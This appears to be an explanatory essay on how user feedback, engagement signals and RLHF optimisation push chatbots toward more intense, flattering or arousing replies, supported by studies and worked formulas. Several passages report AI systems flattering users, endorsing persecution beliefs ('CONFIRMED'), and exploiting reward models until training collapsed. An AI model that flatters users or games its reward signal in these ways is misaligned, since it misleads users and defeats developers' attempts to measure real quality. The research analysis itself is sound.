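After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 for how likeable, engaging and helpful it was. The engagement rating peaked at +0.5 and fell at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare the fall to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. The curve resembles Berlyne's but may have a different cause. A chatbot that claims to have lived a life may put people off because the claim is false.

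On average, users rated the friendlier versions 7.4 points higher than the colder ones for being engaging and 5.4 points higher for being likeable, but only 0.2 points higher for being helpful, which is indistinguishable from zero. So users found the friendlier versions more appealing without finding their answers more useful. Someone who wants company could still reasonably count the extra appeal as an improvement. Some of it may have come from flattery, because the steering vector also made the model more sycophantic.

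### Wanting without liking

People can also pursue things they do not enjoy. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) distinguishes liking, the pleasure of having something, from wanting, the motivation to get it. In early experiments, rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain never voluntarily ate or drank, yet they still licked their lips when an experimenter put something sweet in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more, without any sign that they enjoyed it more.

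People can also seek something without liking it. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a saline infusion or another for a very low dose of cocaine. The dose was too weak for them to feel any pleasure or arousal, and they said that both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more often. A record of their button presses would have shown a preference that they denied having.

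Robinson and Berridge theorize that repeated drug use can make the dopamine system overreact to cues associated with the drug, but only in vulnerable people. Some addiction researchers still link dopamine to pleasure. A theory of drug addiction can't readily be extended to chatbots, but in both cases, choosing something repeatedly doesn't establish that a person enjoys it. Arousal may also play a part, since Robinson and Berridge list emotional excitement among the states that temporarily strengthen wanting.

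Liking is not approval either. Someone can thoroughly enjoy an hour of gossip and afterwards wish they had spent it differently.

### Two selves, one record of behaviour

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this kind of conflict mathematically. In the model, a user scrolls through a feed one item at a time. The user has an impulsive self, which reacts only to the current item, and a reflective self, whose judgement defines the user's real interests. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically continues to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to keep scrolling.

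The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the time an item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness, as in food that makes people want one more bite.

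The user is glad to see 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the reflective self has had enough, but the impulsive self carries on for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which wastes time worth W. This gives two formulas:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self never opens the feed if the net benefit would be negative. The table compares three feeds with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

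| Feed | q | p | Items the user is glad to see | Extra items | Total viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbing | 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Moreish | 4/5 | 1/2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Very moreish | 4/5 | 5/7 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

The absorbing feed and the moreish feed produce sessions of the same average length, but the absorbing one is worth twice as much to the user. A company that optimises for session length would choose the very moreish feed, which is worth nothing to the user. Every increase in p up to that point lengthens the sessions, but any further increase would make the user quit.

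The model also allows for Berlyne's objection, because content that tempts the impulsive self may be more valuable to the reflective self too. Suppose q stays at 4/5 and v rises with moreishness, so that v = 1.5 + 0.8p. The net benefit rises from 2.5 at p = 0 to a peak of 3.5 at p = 0.5. It then falls, while the number of items viewed keeps growing until p reaches about 0.86, where the user views about 11 items and again gains nothing. Some moreishness is good for this user, but session length can't be used to tell how much is best.

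Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants to make users happy, so the failure comes from misreading users' behaviour. Their model doesn't include arousal, though an alarming or thrilling item could plausibly raise p. The model fits signals such as time spent or the number of messages in a chat better than a thumbs-up, which is a small deliberate act.

### What Twitter users reacted to and what they wanted

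*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of preference directly in an audit of Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm had selected by predicting what the user would engage with, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they reported what emotions the author expressed, what they felt themselves, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

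Participants judged the writers of tweets selected by the algorithm to be angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and felt angrier themselves, by 0.27. For political tweets alone, the differences were 0.75 and 0.37. The selected tweets also contained more hostility toward the political side the writer opposed (0.24), and left readers feeling worse about the side they themselves opposed (−0.17).

Milli and colleagues measured specific emotions, not arousal. They found a large increase in anger, as one would expect if arousal drives engagement. But arousal alone cannot explain why expressed sadness, a low-arousal emotion, rose by 0.22, about as much as anxiety (0.23).

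Overall, users valued the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement was of some use as a guide to what they wanted. But for political tweets, they valued the algorithm's choices less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. This selection was happier and less angry, anxious, sad and partisan than the engagement ranking. But most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Choosing the less hostile tweet when users wanted two equally greatly reduced such attacks without narrowing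 the range of views. The engagement algorithm had already chosen half of this small pool of tweets, so a full-scale ranking might behave differently.

Some reactions are closer to approval than others. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and compared their answers with the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed tended to match their values (a mean correlation of .30), but the posts that the algorithm promoted tended to conflict with them slightly (−.15).

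Users' likes and reposts correlated with their values, at between .22 and .41 in each party, but their replies barely did, at −.07 for Democrats and .06 for Republicans. People often reply to argue, and X has reportedly given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The evidence on individual reactions is thin because it comes from only 961 reactions by 149 people, and nobody has yet tested whether the replies cause the mismatch. Still, it suggests that a developer who rewards likes will be rewarding something closer to approval than one who rewards replies.

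### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

People made all of these judgements soon after the experience. Kirk and colleagues instead followed participants for a month. They measured liking with daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting mainly with a weekly question about whether participants felt sad that the week's conversations were over.

In the first session, users rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because users found the friendly chatbots less engaging over time and the cold ones more so. The gap in helpfulness ratings did not narrow in this way. A developer who collected ratings only in the first session would have correctly identified the friendlier versions as more engaging but overestimated their later lead almost threefold. Developers usually collect preferences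 in single interactions, so this bias could affect ordinary training data.

Wanting, by contrast, increased. Participants who used the friendlier versions reported 6 points more sadness at the end of the week. Sadness rose in every group over the month, but it rose faster among these participants. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Those who had used the friendlier versions were also 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, but they reported no better emotional or social health after the month than those who had used the colder versions.

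Averages can hide how individuals change, so Kirk and colleagues also classified each participant's trajectory. For 45% of participants, liking and wanting rose together. Another 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, the pattern the researchers associate with dependency. They estimate that one additional person would develop this pattern for every 23 who used a friendlier version instead of a colder one.

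Sadness at parting is a mild form of wanting, much weaker than the compulsion of addiction, and people also feel it about things that are good for them. The evidence from behaviour was less clear. At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, but the share was not significantly higher when the friendlier versions were taken together.

The trial provides little evidence about arousal. Participants who discussed emotional topics rated how activated they felt before and after each conversation, and arousal declined over the month in all conditions. The friendlier versions improved people's mood at first, which is an effect on valence, but this benefit faded.

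### What considered approval could mean

Considered approval requires reflection and knowledge of the consequences, and each practical measure captures only part of this. Asking people whether they want more of something, as Milli and colleagues did, makes them pause, but they answer seconds after reading and can't know how seeing it regularly would affect them. Their answers also reflect their prejudices, not just their better judgement. Comparing outputs with people's stated values depends less on momentary impulse, but values such as tradition and caring are too general to settle whether a particular answer was good.

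Developers could instead look at whether people come back. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this is a reflective decision, so developers should learn more from it than from the length of a session. But the people in Kirk and colleagues' trial who wanted the chatbot more and liked it less might well come back too. Measures of wellbeing don't rely on anyone's opinion of the chatbot, but so much else affects wellbeing that these measures can rarely show whether one answer was better than another.

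In training, developers can also wait before asking for a rating, which lets excitement fade and consequences appear. The user who asked about the ten-kilometre race might give the excited answer a thumbs up on Friday and know by Monday whether taking the first half slowly had worked. But the weather and a bad night's sleep would also have affected the result, and the user might blame sound advice for a miserable run. After a year of such answers, the user might also have come to expect excitement, and would then judge the chatbot by a standard it had helped to set.

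## Who leaves feedback, and how that tilts the record

Delaying the request for a rating only helps if people answer it, and most replies never get a rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google, who pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) found that users of an AI research assistant rated fewer than 2% of its reports. On Meta's chatbot, about 0.1% of replies get a heart. A log of reactions therefore shows what people thought only in the rare cases where something moved them to press a button.

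Statisticians say that data are missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. If people with high incomes tend to skip the income question in a survey, the average of the answers will be too low, and surveying more people in the same way won't fix it. Hearts have the same problem. Users who dislike a reply don't give it a heart, and users who mildly like it probably seldom do, so a missing heart in the log doesn't show which of the two reactions a user had.

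### Equal approval, unequal hearts

Suppose a chatbot writes 800,000 calm replies and 200,000 excited ones, and users like 70% of each kind. Suppose also that satisfied users are more likely to press the heart on an excited reply. The rates below are invented.

| | Calm | Excited |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Replies that users like | 560,000 | 140,000 |
| Chance that a liked reply gets a heart | 0.05% | 0.3% |
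| Hearts | 280 | 420 |
| Hearts per 100,000 replies | 35 | 210 |

Excited replies are a fifth of the total and get 60% of the hearts, though users like them no more than calm ones. A model trained to predict hearts will learn that an excited reply is six times as likely to get one. That prediction is correct, but a developer would be wrong to use it as a measure of approval. At these rates, excited replies would get hearts as often as calm ones even if users liked only about 12% of them. Collecting a billion replies would only make the 60% figure more statistically certain.

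Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, express the problem as a formula:

Y = Y* × T

Y* is 1 if the user likes the reply and 0 otherwise, and T is 1 if the user acts on their opinion. The log records a reaction, Y, only when Y* and T are both 1. A developer who treated every reply without a heart as a failure would mislabel 699,300 liked replies in the example. T also varies with the kind of reply. Wang and colleagues point out that people may copy a good factual answer into their notes but rarely copy a reply from a casual chat, however much they enjoyed it.

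Wang and colleagues propose training one model to predict liking and another to predict acting. But from hearts alone, a developer can estimate only the product of the two probabilities. The hearts in the table would be the same if users liked 70% of excited replies and about 11.7% of calm ones, and gave hearts to 0.3% of the replies they liked of either kind. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs other evidence or an assumption. Wang and colleagues tested their method on simulated reactions and set the probability of acting themselves, so the tests do not show how much it varies among real users.

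At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that heart reactions cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often give them when closing a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Goodbyes are unlikely to be twice as good as other replies, so whether users leave a heart probably depends on the occasion as well as the quality of the reply. But goodbyes are more warm than arousing, and Han and colleagues did not measure arousal.

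### Extreme opinions in online reviews

Researchers have studied this kind of self-selection most thoroughly in product reviews. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) collected more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms for *The polarity of online reviews*. On most platforms, most ratings were at the positive end of the scale, some were at the negative end, and few were in between. Using experiments and surveys as well as the reviews, they confirmed that people with extreme opinions are more likely to post a review. The strength of the pattern varied across platforms with how selective customers were about what they reviewed.

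Why moderate customers stay silent is less clear. They may get less out of posting a review, or they may drop out before they get round to it. *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?* (Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin, 2019) develops the second explanation as an alternative to the first. In either case, a prompt should lead some of them to post, and *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* (Karaman, 2020) found that asking customers for reviews made the reviews more representative. A chatbot that occasionally asks for a rating should likewise get a less extreme sample than one that only provides a rating button, though users can still ignore the request.

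These studies measured how far an opinion was from the middle of a scale, which is a matter of valence rather than arousal. A customer can be completely satisfied with a kettle and still feel calm. Extreme opinions and high arousal often go together, but reviews cannot show which of the two makes people post.

### Feedback in chat logs

People also give feedback in their follow-up messages. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in about a hundred conversations from two public collections. In later turns, more than half of messages contained feedback, such as a request to label the y-axis of a plot. Nearly all of it was negative. In a separate set of conversations, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, since satisfied users often just leave.

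Users probably also type more complaints than praise because a complaint may get them a better answer and praise won't.

This practical motive limits how much arousal can explain. Nam and colleagues classified the sentiment of developers' messages with a language model and found that about 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive. Only 0.2% were extremely negative, like "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!", and 0.03% extremely positive. Sentiment measures valence, not arousal, but since so few messages were extreme, most written complaints are probably ordinary corrections rather than outbursts.

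Pressing a feedback button usually brings the user no such benefit. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a study with eBay users and staff, found that feedback features often failed to explain what users would gain, or offered only a vague promise to improve the model. With so little to gain, people may need some other reason to press the button, which could be a feeling such as gratitude or irritation, but could also be habit or a wish to help.

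Little is known about who leaves feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users about who submits it and why. More than three quarters of respondents were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. But the researchers recruited partly through AI forums and a paid survey site, so the skew may reflect how they found respondents rather than who uses the feedback button.

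Users' praise can be a poor guide to what a developer should reward. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for answering a request it should have refused, and others encouraged it to go further. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Those in which Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. In some severe cases from a separate sample, Claude endorsed stories of persecution in emphatic language such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The study did not test whether the emphasis itself earned approval. Its ratings also come only from people who chose to leave them, and someone who regrets a conversation a week later is unlikely to return to change their rating.

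Researchers disagree about how useful written feedback is for training. When Liu and colleagues used complaints to generate better training answers, the resulting models improved on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the usual tests are at fault. They had two models revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. The complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. In cases where only the revision informed by the complaint had fixed the problem, an AI judge rated that revision better only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

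The figures for real conversations are approximate, because human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on what counted as fixed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also kept only the 47.9% of complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a personal requirement, so training every answer on that complaint would be a mistake. The study's result is still good evidence that complaints contain useful information, but that information is in the wording, which a heart reaction lacks.

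Cleaning the data can also worsen selection bias. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (2026) describes a system that learns from whether users' problems were resolved. It leaves out conversations that end in silence when it's unclear what the silence means. According to the paper, this makes the labels less noisy but biases the sample. A consistent difference in who responds remains as the data set grows, even though random errors tend to cancel out.

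### Where arousal can enter each signal

Developers can choose among several kinds of feedback, and arousal can affect each at a different point.

| Signal | How a reply gets into the record | Where arousal can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary heart or thumbs-up | A satisfied user decides to press it | The decision to react, and the judgement |
| Thumbs-down | A dissatisfied user decides to press it | Anger or frustration prompts the reaction |
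| Forced choice between two answers | A user compares both and picks one | The judgement, and the decision to take part |
| Conversation length | The system logs every conversation | Excitement or frustration prolongs the exchange |
| Return visits | The system logs every user | Wanting more brings the user back |
| Paid rating under guidelines | The developer assigns the reply to a rater | The judgement, as far as the guidelines leave room |

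Thumbs-down ratings could cancel the bias in thumbs-up ratings. In the example of the million replies, suppose users who dislike a reply press thumbs-down as often as satisfied users press the heart, 0.05% of the time for calm replies and 0.3% for excited ones. Calm replies then get 280 positive reactions and 120 negative, and excited ones get 420 and 180. Both are 70% positive, which matches the true share of satisfied users. If excitement makes only satisfied users more likely to react, excited replies get just 30 negative reactions and appear to be 93% positive. The experiments in which arousal strengthened dislike as well as liking support the first case, but they were about attraction to strangers, not chatbot answers.

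Anger also affects which failures a developer hears about. A wrong command that breaks a programmer's build an hour before a deadline is likely to get a thumbs-down, while a slightly wrong date in an essay may get no rating because the user never notices it. Training on thumbs-down ratings would discourage infuriating mistakes more than unnoticed ones, even where the unnoticed ones do more harm.

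Making users choose between two answers removes most of the self-selection within that pair. On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, a user asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and ranks them. Because the same person judges both, the excited answer is recorded no more often than the calm one. Arousal can still sway the user's judgement, for reasons ranging from misattribution to honest enjoyment.

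People also decide whether to vote at all, so a choice between two answers is forced only if they can't leave without voting. Suppose 100 people see a calm answer and an excited one, and 50 prefer each. If 30% of those who prefer the excited answer vote, but only 20% of those who prefer the calm one do, the excited answer wins by 15 votes to 10, a 60% win rate, even though opinion is evenly divided. The people who visit sites that collect these votes may be unusual too. Liu and colleagues note that conversations from Chatbot Arena contain more edge cases and ill-defined tasks than those from a free chatbot that people used for everyday work.

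Conversation length can be measured even when users don't choose to leave feedback, but using it as a reward can favour failed conversations. Among the Google developers, negative conversations averaged about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones. Training the assistant to prolong conversations might therefore teach it to frustrate users.

Return visits may be a better measure of lasting satisfaction, although they are only weakly linked to other signals. Nam and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between the sentiment of a developer's messages and whether they used the assistant again in the following weeks. Most of those who returned were close to neutral, so there is no sign that strong feeling brought them back to this workplace tool. For the research assistant, clicks on links to papers predicted return visits better than thumbs did.

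To decide which reaction to train on, Han and colleagues compared users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active in the second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of replies a user gave a heart went with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but someone who arrives enthusiastic about chatbots may still both give more hearts and stay longer, whatever the replies are like.

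Paid raters avoid most of these problems because they rate whatever the developer assigns them, including dull replies that nobody would volunteer an opinion on. Guidelines can tell them to put accuracy before tone, but a lively answer may still seem better to them. Han and colleagues object that expert raters' judgements may not match what ordinary users want. A rater who isn't racing on Sunday can check whether the advice about the first half is sound, but has to guess whether a nervous runner would have wanted the exclamation marks.

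## How training enlarges a small preference for intensity

Even a careful paid rater may slightly favour the livelier of two sound answers. A model that copied this preference would become only slightly livelier. But training optimises for high scores, so a small difference in score can greatly change how often the model writes each kind of answer.

A short, idealised calculation shows what determines the size of the change. It treats quality and arousal as single numbers that follow normal distributions, and assumes that training finds the best possible policy. It is more reliable for the direction of a change and rough proportions than for forecasts.

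### The formula that training approximates

A developer who maximised reward alone might get a policy that repeats whatever text the reward model overrates. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which according to Lambert is most often the instruction-tuned model that training started from. For each prompt, training then looks for the policy π that maximises

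average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the old policy. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the average, over the answers the new policy writes, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old. The number β is the price of that movement. The best policy has an exact solution:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

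Here y is an answer, r(y) is its reward, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the solution as a belief update, with the old policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Of the two pleasant answers about the ten-kilometre race, 60 of 100 raters chose the excited one, and the reward gap was 0.405. If the old policy writes the two equally often, the solution raises the odds of the excited answer from 1 to exp(0.405/β), which equals 1.5 to the power 1/β.

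| β | Odds of excited to calm | Share of excited answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

At β = 1, the new policy reproduces the raters' split, and lower values exaggerate the split. Developers often set β far below 1. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) used 0.02 in one experiment. However, the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

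### A reward with two parts

Real answers are not simply calm or excited, so it helps to write the reward as a sum:

r = w·q + λ·a

Here q is the quality of the answer's content, a is the arousal it expresses, and w and λ are the weights the reward model gives them. A small λ means a weak preference for intensity. If λ = 0.1, an answer one unit more arousing than an equally good alternative wins 52.5% of comparisons. A developer would need about 3,000 such comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the preference. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes that reward models can prefer exclamation marks, which are a sign of arousal but not a measure of it.

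Suppose that across the old policy's answers, quality and arousal are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σq and σa and averages of zero. The probability density of arousal is then proportional to exp(−a²/2σa²). Training multiplies it by exp(λa/β). Completing the square shows that the product is another normal distribution with the same spread and a new average:

shift in mean arousal = λσa²/β

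With λ = 0.1, σa = 1 and β = 0.05, the shift is 0.1/0.05 = 2 standard deviations. A preference that leads the more arousing answer to win 52.5% of comparisons would make the average new answer more arousing than about 98% of the old ones.

The same formula also shows where the idealisation breaks down. If w = 1 and quality has the same spread as arousal, quality would rise by 20 standard deviations, which no real model could manage. Normal distributions have no ceiling, and real training usually stops well short of the optimum. A more cautious estimate fixes the distance the policy moves instead of β. If the divergence from the old policy is K, the formulas above give

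shift in mean arousal, in standard deviations = ρ√(2K)

where ρ is the correlation between arousal and reward across the old policy's answers. In this example ρ is about 0.1, so a divergence of 10 would raise arousal by 0.45 standard deviations. That is noticeable, but far less dramatic than 2.

### When lively answers are also better or worse

Quality and arousal are unlikely to be fully independent. An encouraging answer may explain more, or an excited one may skip the warnings. If c is the covariance of quality and arousal across the old policy's answers, the shift becomes

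shift in mean arousal = (λσa² + w·c)/β

Lamparth and colleagues derive the general version for any number of features. The table keeps λ = 0.1 and β = 0.05 and sets w to 1. Both standard deviations are also set to 1, so the covariance equals the correlation.

| Correlation between quality and arousal | Shift in mean arousal |
|---|---|
| +0.05 | +3 |
| 0 | +2 |
| −0.05 | +1 |
| −0.10 | 0 |
| −0.15 | −1 |

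The drift vanishes when livelier answers are just bad enough to cancel the preference for them, and reverses when they are worse than that. Arousal can also rise when λ is zero and the reward model scores only quality, if the better answers happen to be livelier. A rise in intensity after training therefore does not show that the reward model favoured intensity. On reflection, people might approve of the part of the rise that comes from better answers.

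In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that, under weak optimisation, the average of any feature changes by approximately its covariance with the reward, divided by β, even if the distributions are not normal. They tested this on sycophancy. For each prompt in which a user stated a false belief, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average reward. Selecting answers by reward increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

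The experiment did not measure arousal, but the theorem applies to any feature of an answer. The theorem's simple form can fail under strong optimisation, when a few answers with extremely high rewards outweigh the averages.

### Why the problem may grow as models improve

When quality and arousal are independent, the ratio of the two shifts doesn't depend on β:

arousal shift / quality shift = λσa² / (wσq²)

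With w = 1, λ = 0.2 and equal spreads of 1, arousal moves 0.2 units for each unit of quality. If the model improves until nearly all its candidate answers are good, and the spread of quality falls to 0.3, the ratio rises to 0.2/0.3², or about 2.2. The reward model has not changed, but the candidates now differ more in tone than in substance, so tone is most of what training can change.

At a fixed β, however, arousal shifts no further than before, and the ratio rises only because quality gains less. Arousal shifts further only if the optimisation becomes stronger. Many algorithms strengthen it by dividing rewards by their standard deviation, which they do to keep training stable. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this division multiplies the effective β by the standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviation falls from 1.02 to 0.36 as the answers become more alike, so the arousal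 shift becomes 2.8 times as large.

Two papers have found related problems with this rescaling step, though neither measured arousal. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows that rescaling magnifies noise when answers differ little in true quality, and reports better results without it when rewards are noisy. For image generators, *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes popular reward models that give nearly identical scores to different images generated from the same prompt. Rescaling then directs most of the training toward "spurious tiny differences", and the scores keep rising while the images get worse.

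Some evidence also suggests that better models need not drift further. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a policy's answers get similar rewards, which limits the drift unless the rewards are rescaled. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimisation, as the calculation predicts, but exploited the reward model's errors about as much as the smaller one did. This evidence is limited because it covers only two sizes of an old model. Developers can also restore the spread in answer quality by training on harder prompts.

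### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also optimise without changing the policy. In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n answers and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of four answers scores on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. Its expected arousal, in standard deviations above the mean, is 1.03 times the correlation between arousal and reward, so a correlation of 0.2 gives 0.21.

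A correlation of 0.2 means that arousal accounts for 4% of the variation in reward, which is small but plausible for a stylistic bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models favour answers that resemble the style of particular language models. Such resemblance accounted for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average and 4–16% for individual models.

| Answers to choose from | Winner's reward, in standard deviations | Winner's arousal, if the correlation is 0.2 | Divergence from the old policy, at most |
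|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.35 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.47 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 5.91 |

The last column is log n − (n − 1)/n, which *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats as an upper bound. Arousal rises quickly at first and then slowly, because each further gain in reward requires many more candidates.

The drift can accumulate if the developer trains the policy on the winners and repeats the process. Ten rounds of best-of-four would add about 2.1 standard deviations if each new policy's answers were as varied as the old one's. If the policy instead copies the winners exactly, its answers become less varied. Choosing the best of four from a policy that already writes best-of-four winners is the same as choosing the best of 16 from the original, so ten rounds are equivalent to choosing the best of about a million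 and add only about one standard deviation in total.

### What stops the drift

**A reward that peaks.** So far the reward has risen with arousal without limit, which is unrealistic if people dislike extremes. Berlyne's inverted U suggests subtracting a term that grows with the square of arousal:

r = w·q + λ·a − b·a²

The reward now peaks at a = λ/(2b). Completing the square again, for independent quality and arousal, gives

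new mean arousal = λσa² / (β + 2bσa²)

Let λ = 0.1, σa = 1 and b = 0.025, so that the reward peaks at an arousal of 2. At β = 0.05, mean arousal rises to 1.0, half what it would reach without the squared term. At β = 0.01, it rises to 1.67, compared with 10 without the squared term. Mean arousal never exceeds 2, however weak the penalty is.

This works only if the raters' comparisons included answers more intense than the peak. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that reward models' preference for length is non-linear, so they can learn curves of some kind. Even then, the peak is the intensity that earns the best reactions, which may be higher than people would approve of on reflection.

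The shift in arousal is proportional to σa², so halving the spread of arousal among the policy's answers cuts the shift to a quarter, and a policy whose answers are all equally calm doesn't shift at all. But if even 2% of the old policy's race answers were excited, the reward gap of 0.405 would raise their share to 54% at β = 0.1. In practice, excited answers might take a long time to appear in training, which uses only answers the policy writes.

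Doubling the KL penalty's coefficient, β, halves both the shift in arousal and the gain in quality, because the penalty applies to changes whether or not the developer wants them. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early.

Keeping the new policy close to the old one can also fail altogether as a safeguard. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if a reward model's errors are occasionally enormous, some policies can earn unlimited reward while staying close to the old policy and being no more useful. The reward models measured in the paper appeared not to have such errors.

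Some developers now leave out the penalty when they train models to reason. *DAPO* (2025) describes one such system, but that system uses a fixed rule to reward correct final answers and gives no credit for an exciting tone. Leaving out the penalty is riskier when the reward comes from a model of human reactions.

A developer can cancel the direct preference for arousal by adding a penalty on arousal with a weight equal to λ. But developers penalise what they can measure, and this can have side effects. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length while training a small Llama model, its average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, but its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy had changed. A penalty on exclamation marks might similarly lead a model to use more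 dramatic words.

Correcting several biases at once may work better. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited the final layer of five reward models to reduce their reliance on features such as length, confidence and sycophancy. Policies optimised against one of the edited models were less wordy and less sycophantic, and their outputs were judged to be of similar quality. This supports the causal claim behind the additive reward that lowering a feature's weight reduces the drift, though arousal was not one of the features edited.

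**Prompts that call for calm.** The weight λ can vary between prompts. Suppose it is +0.1 on the 70% of prompts where raters like energy and −0.1 on the 30% where they dislike it, such as questions about a bereavement. With β = 0.05, a policy that distinguishes the two groups becomes 2 standard deviations more intense on the first and 2 less intense on the second. A policy that uses the same tone for every prompt responds to the average weight, 0.04, and becomes 0.8 standard deviations more intense everywhere, including in its answers to bereaved people. Both policies become 0.8 more intense on average, so a developer who tracked only the average could not tell them apart.

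### Over-optimisation

The drift toward intensity would be a case of over-optimisation, in which a policy's score keeps rising after its true quality has stopped improving. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to favour apologies, which the policy exploited until training collapsed. This example involves tone, although apologies are not very emotionally arousing.

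Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on the labels. As they optimised against a small model, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the large model's score followed the curve

true score = d × (A − B·d)

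where d is the square root of the KL divergence and A and B are constants.

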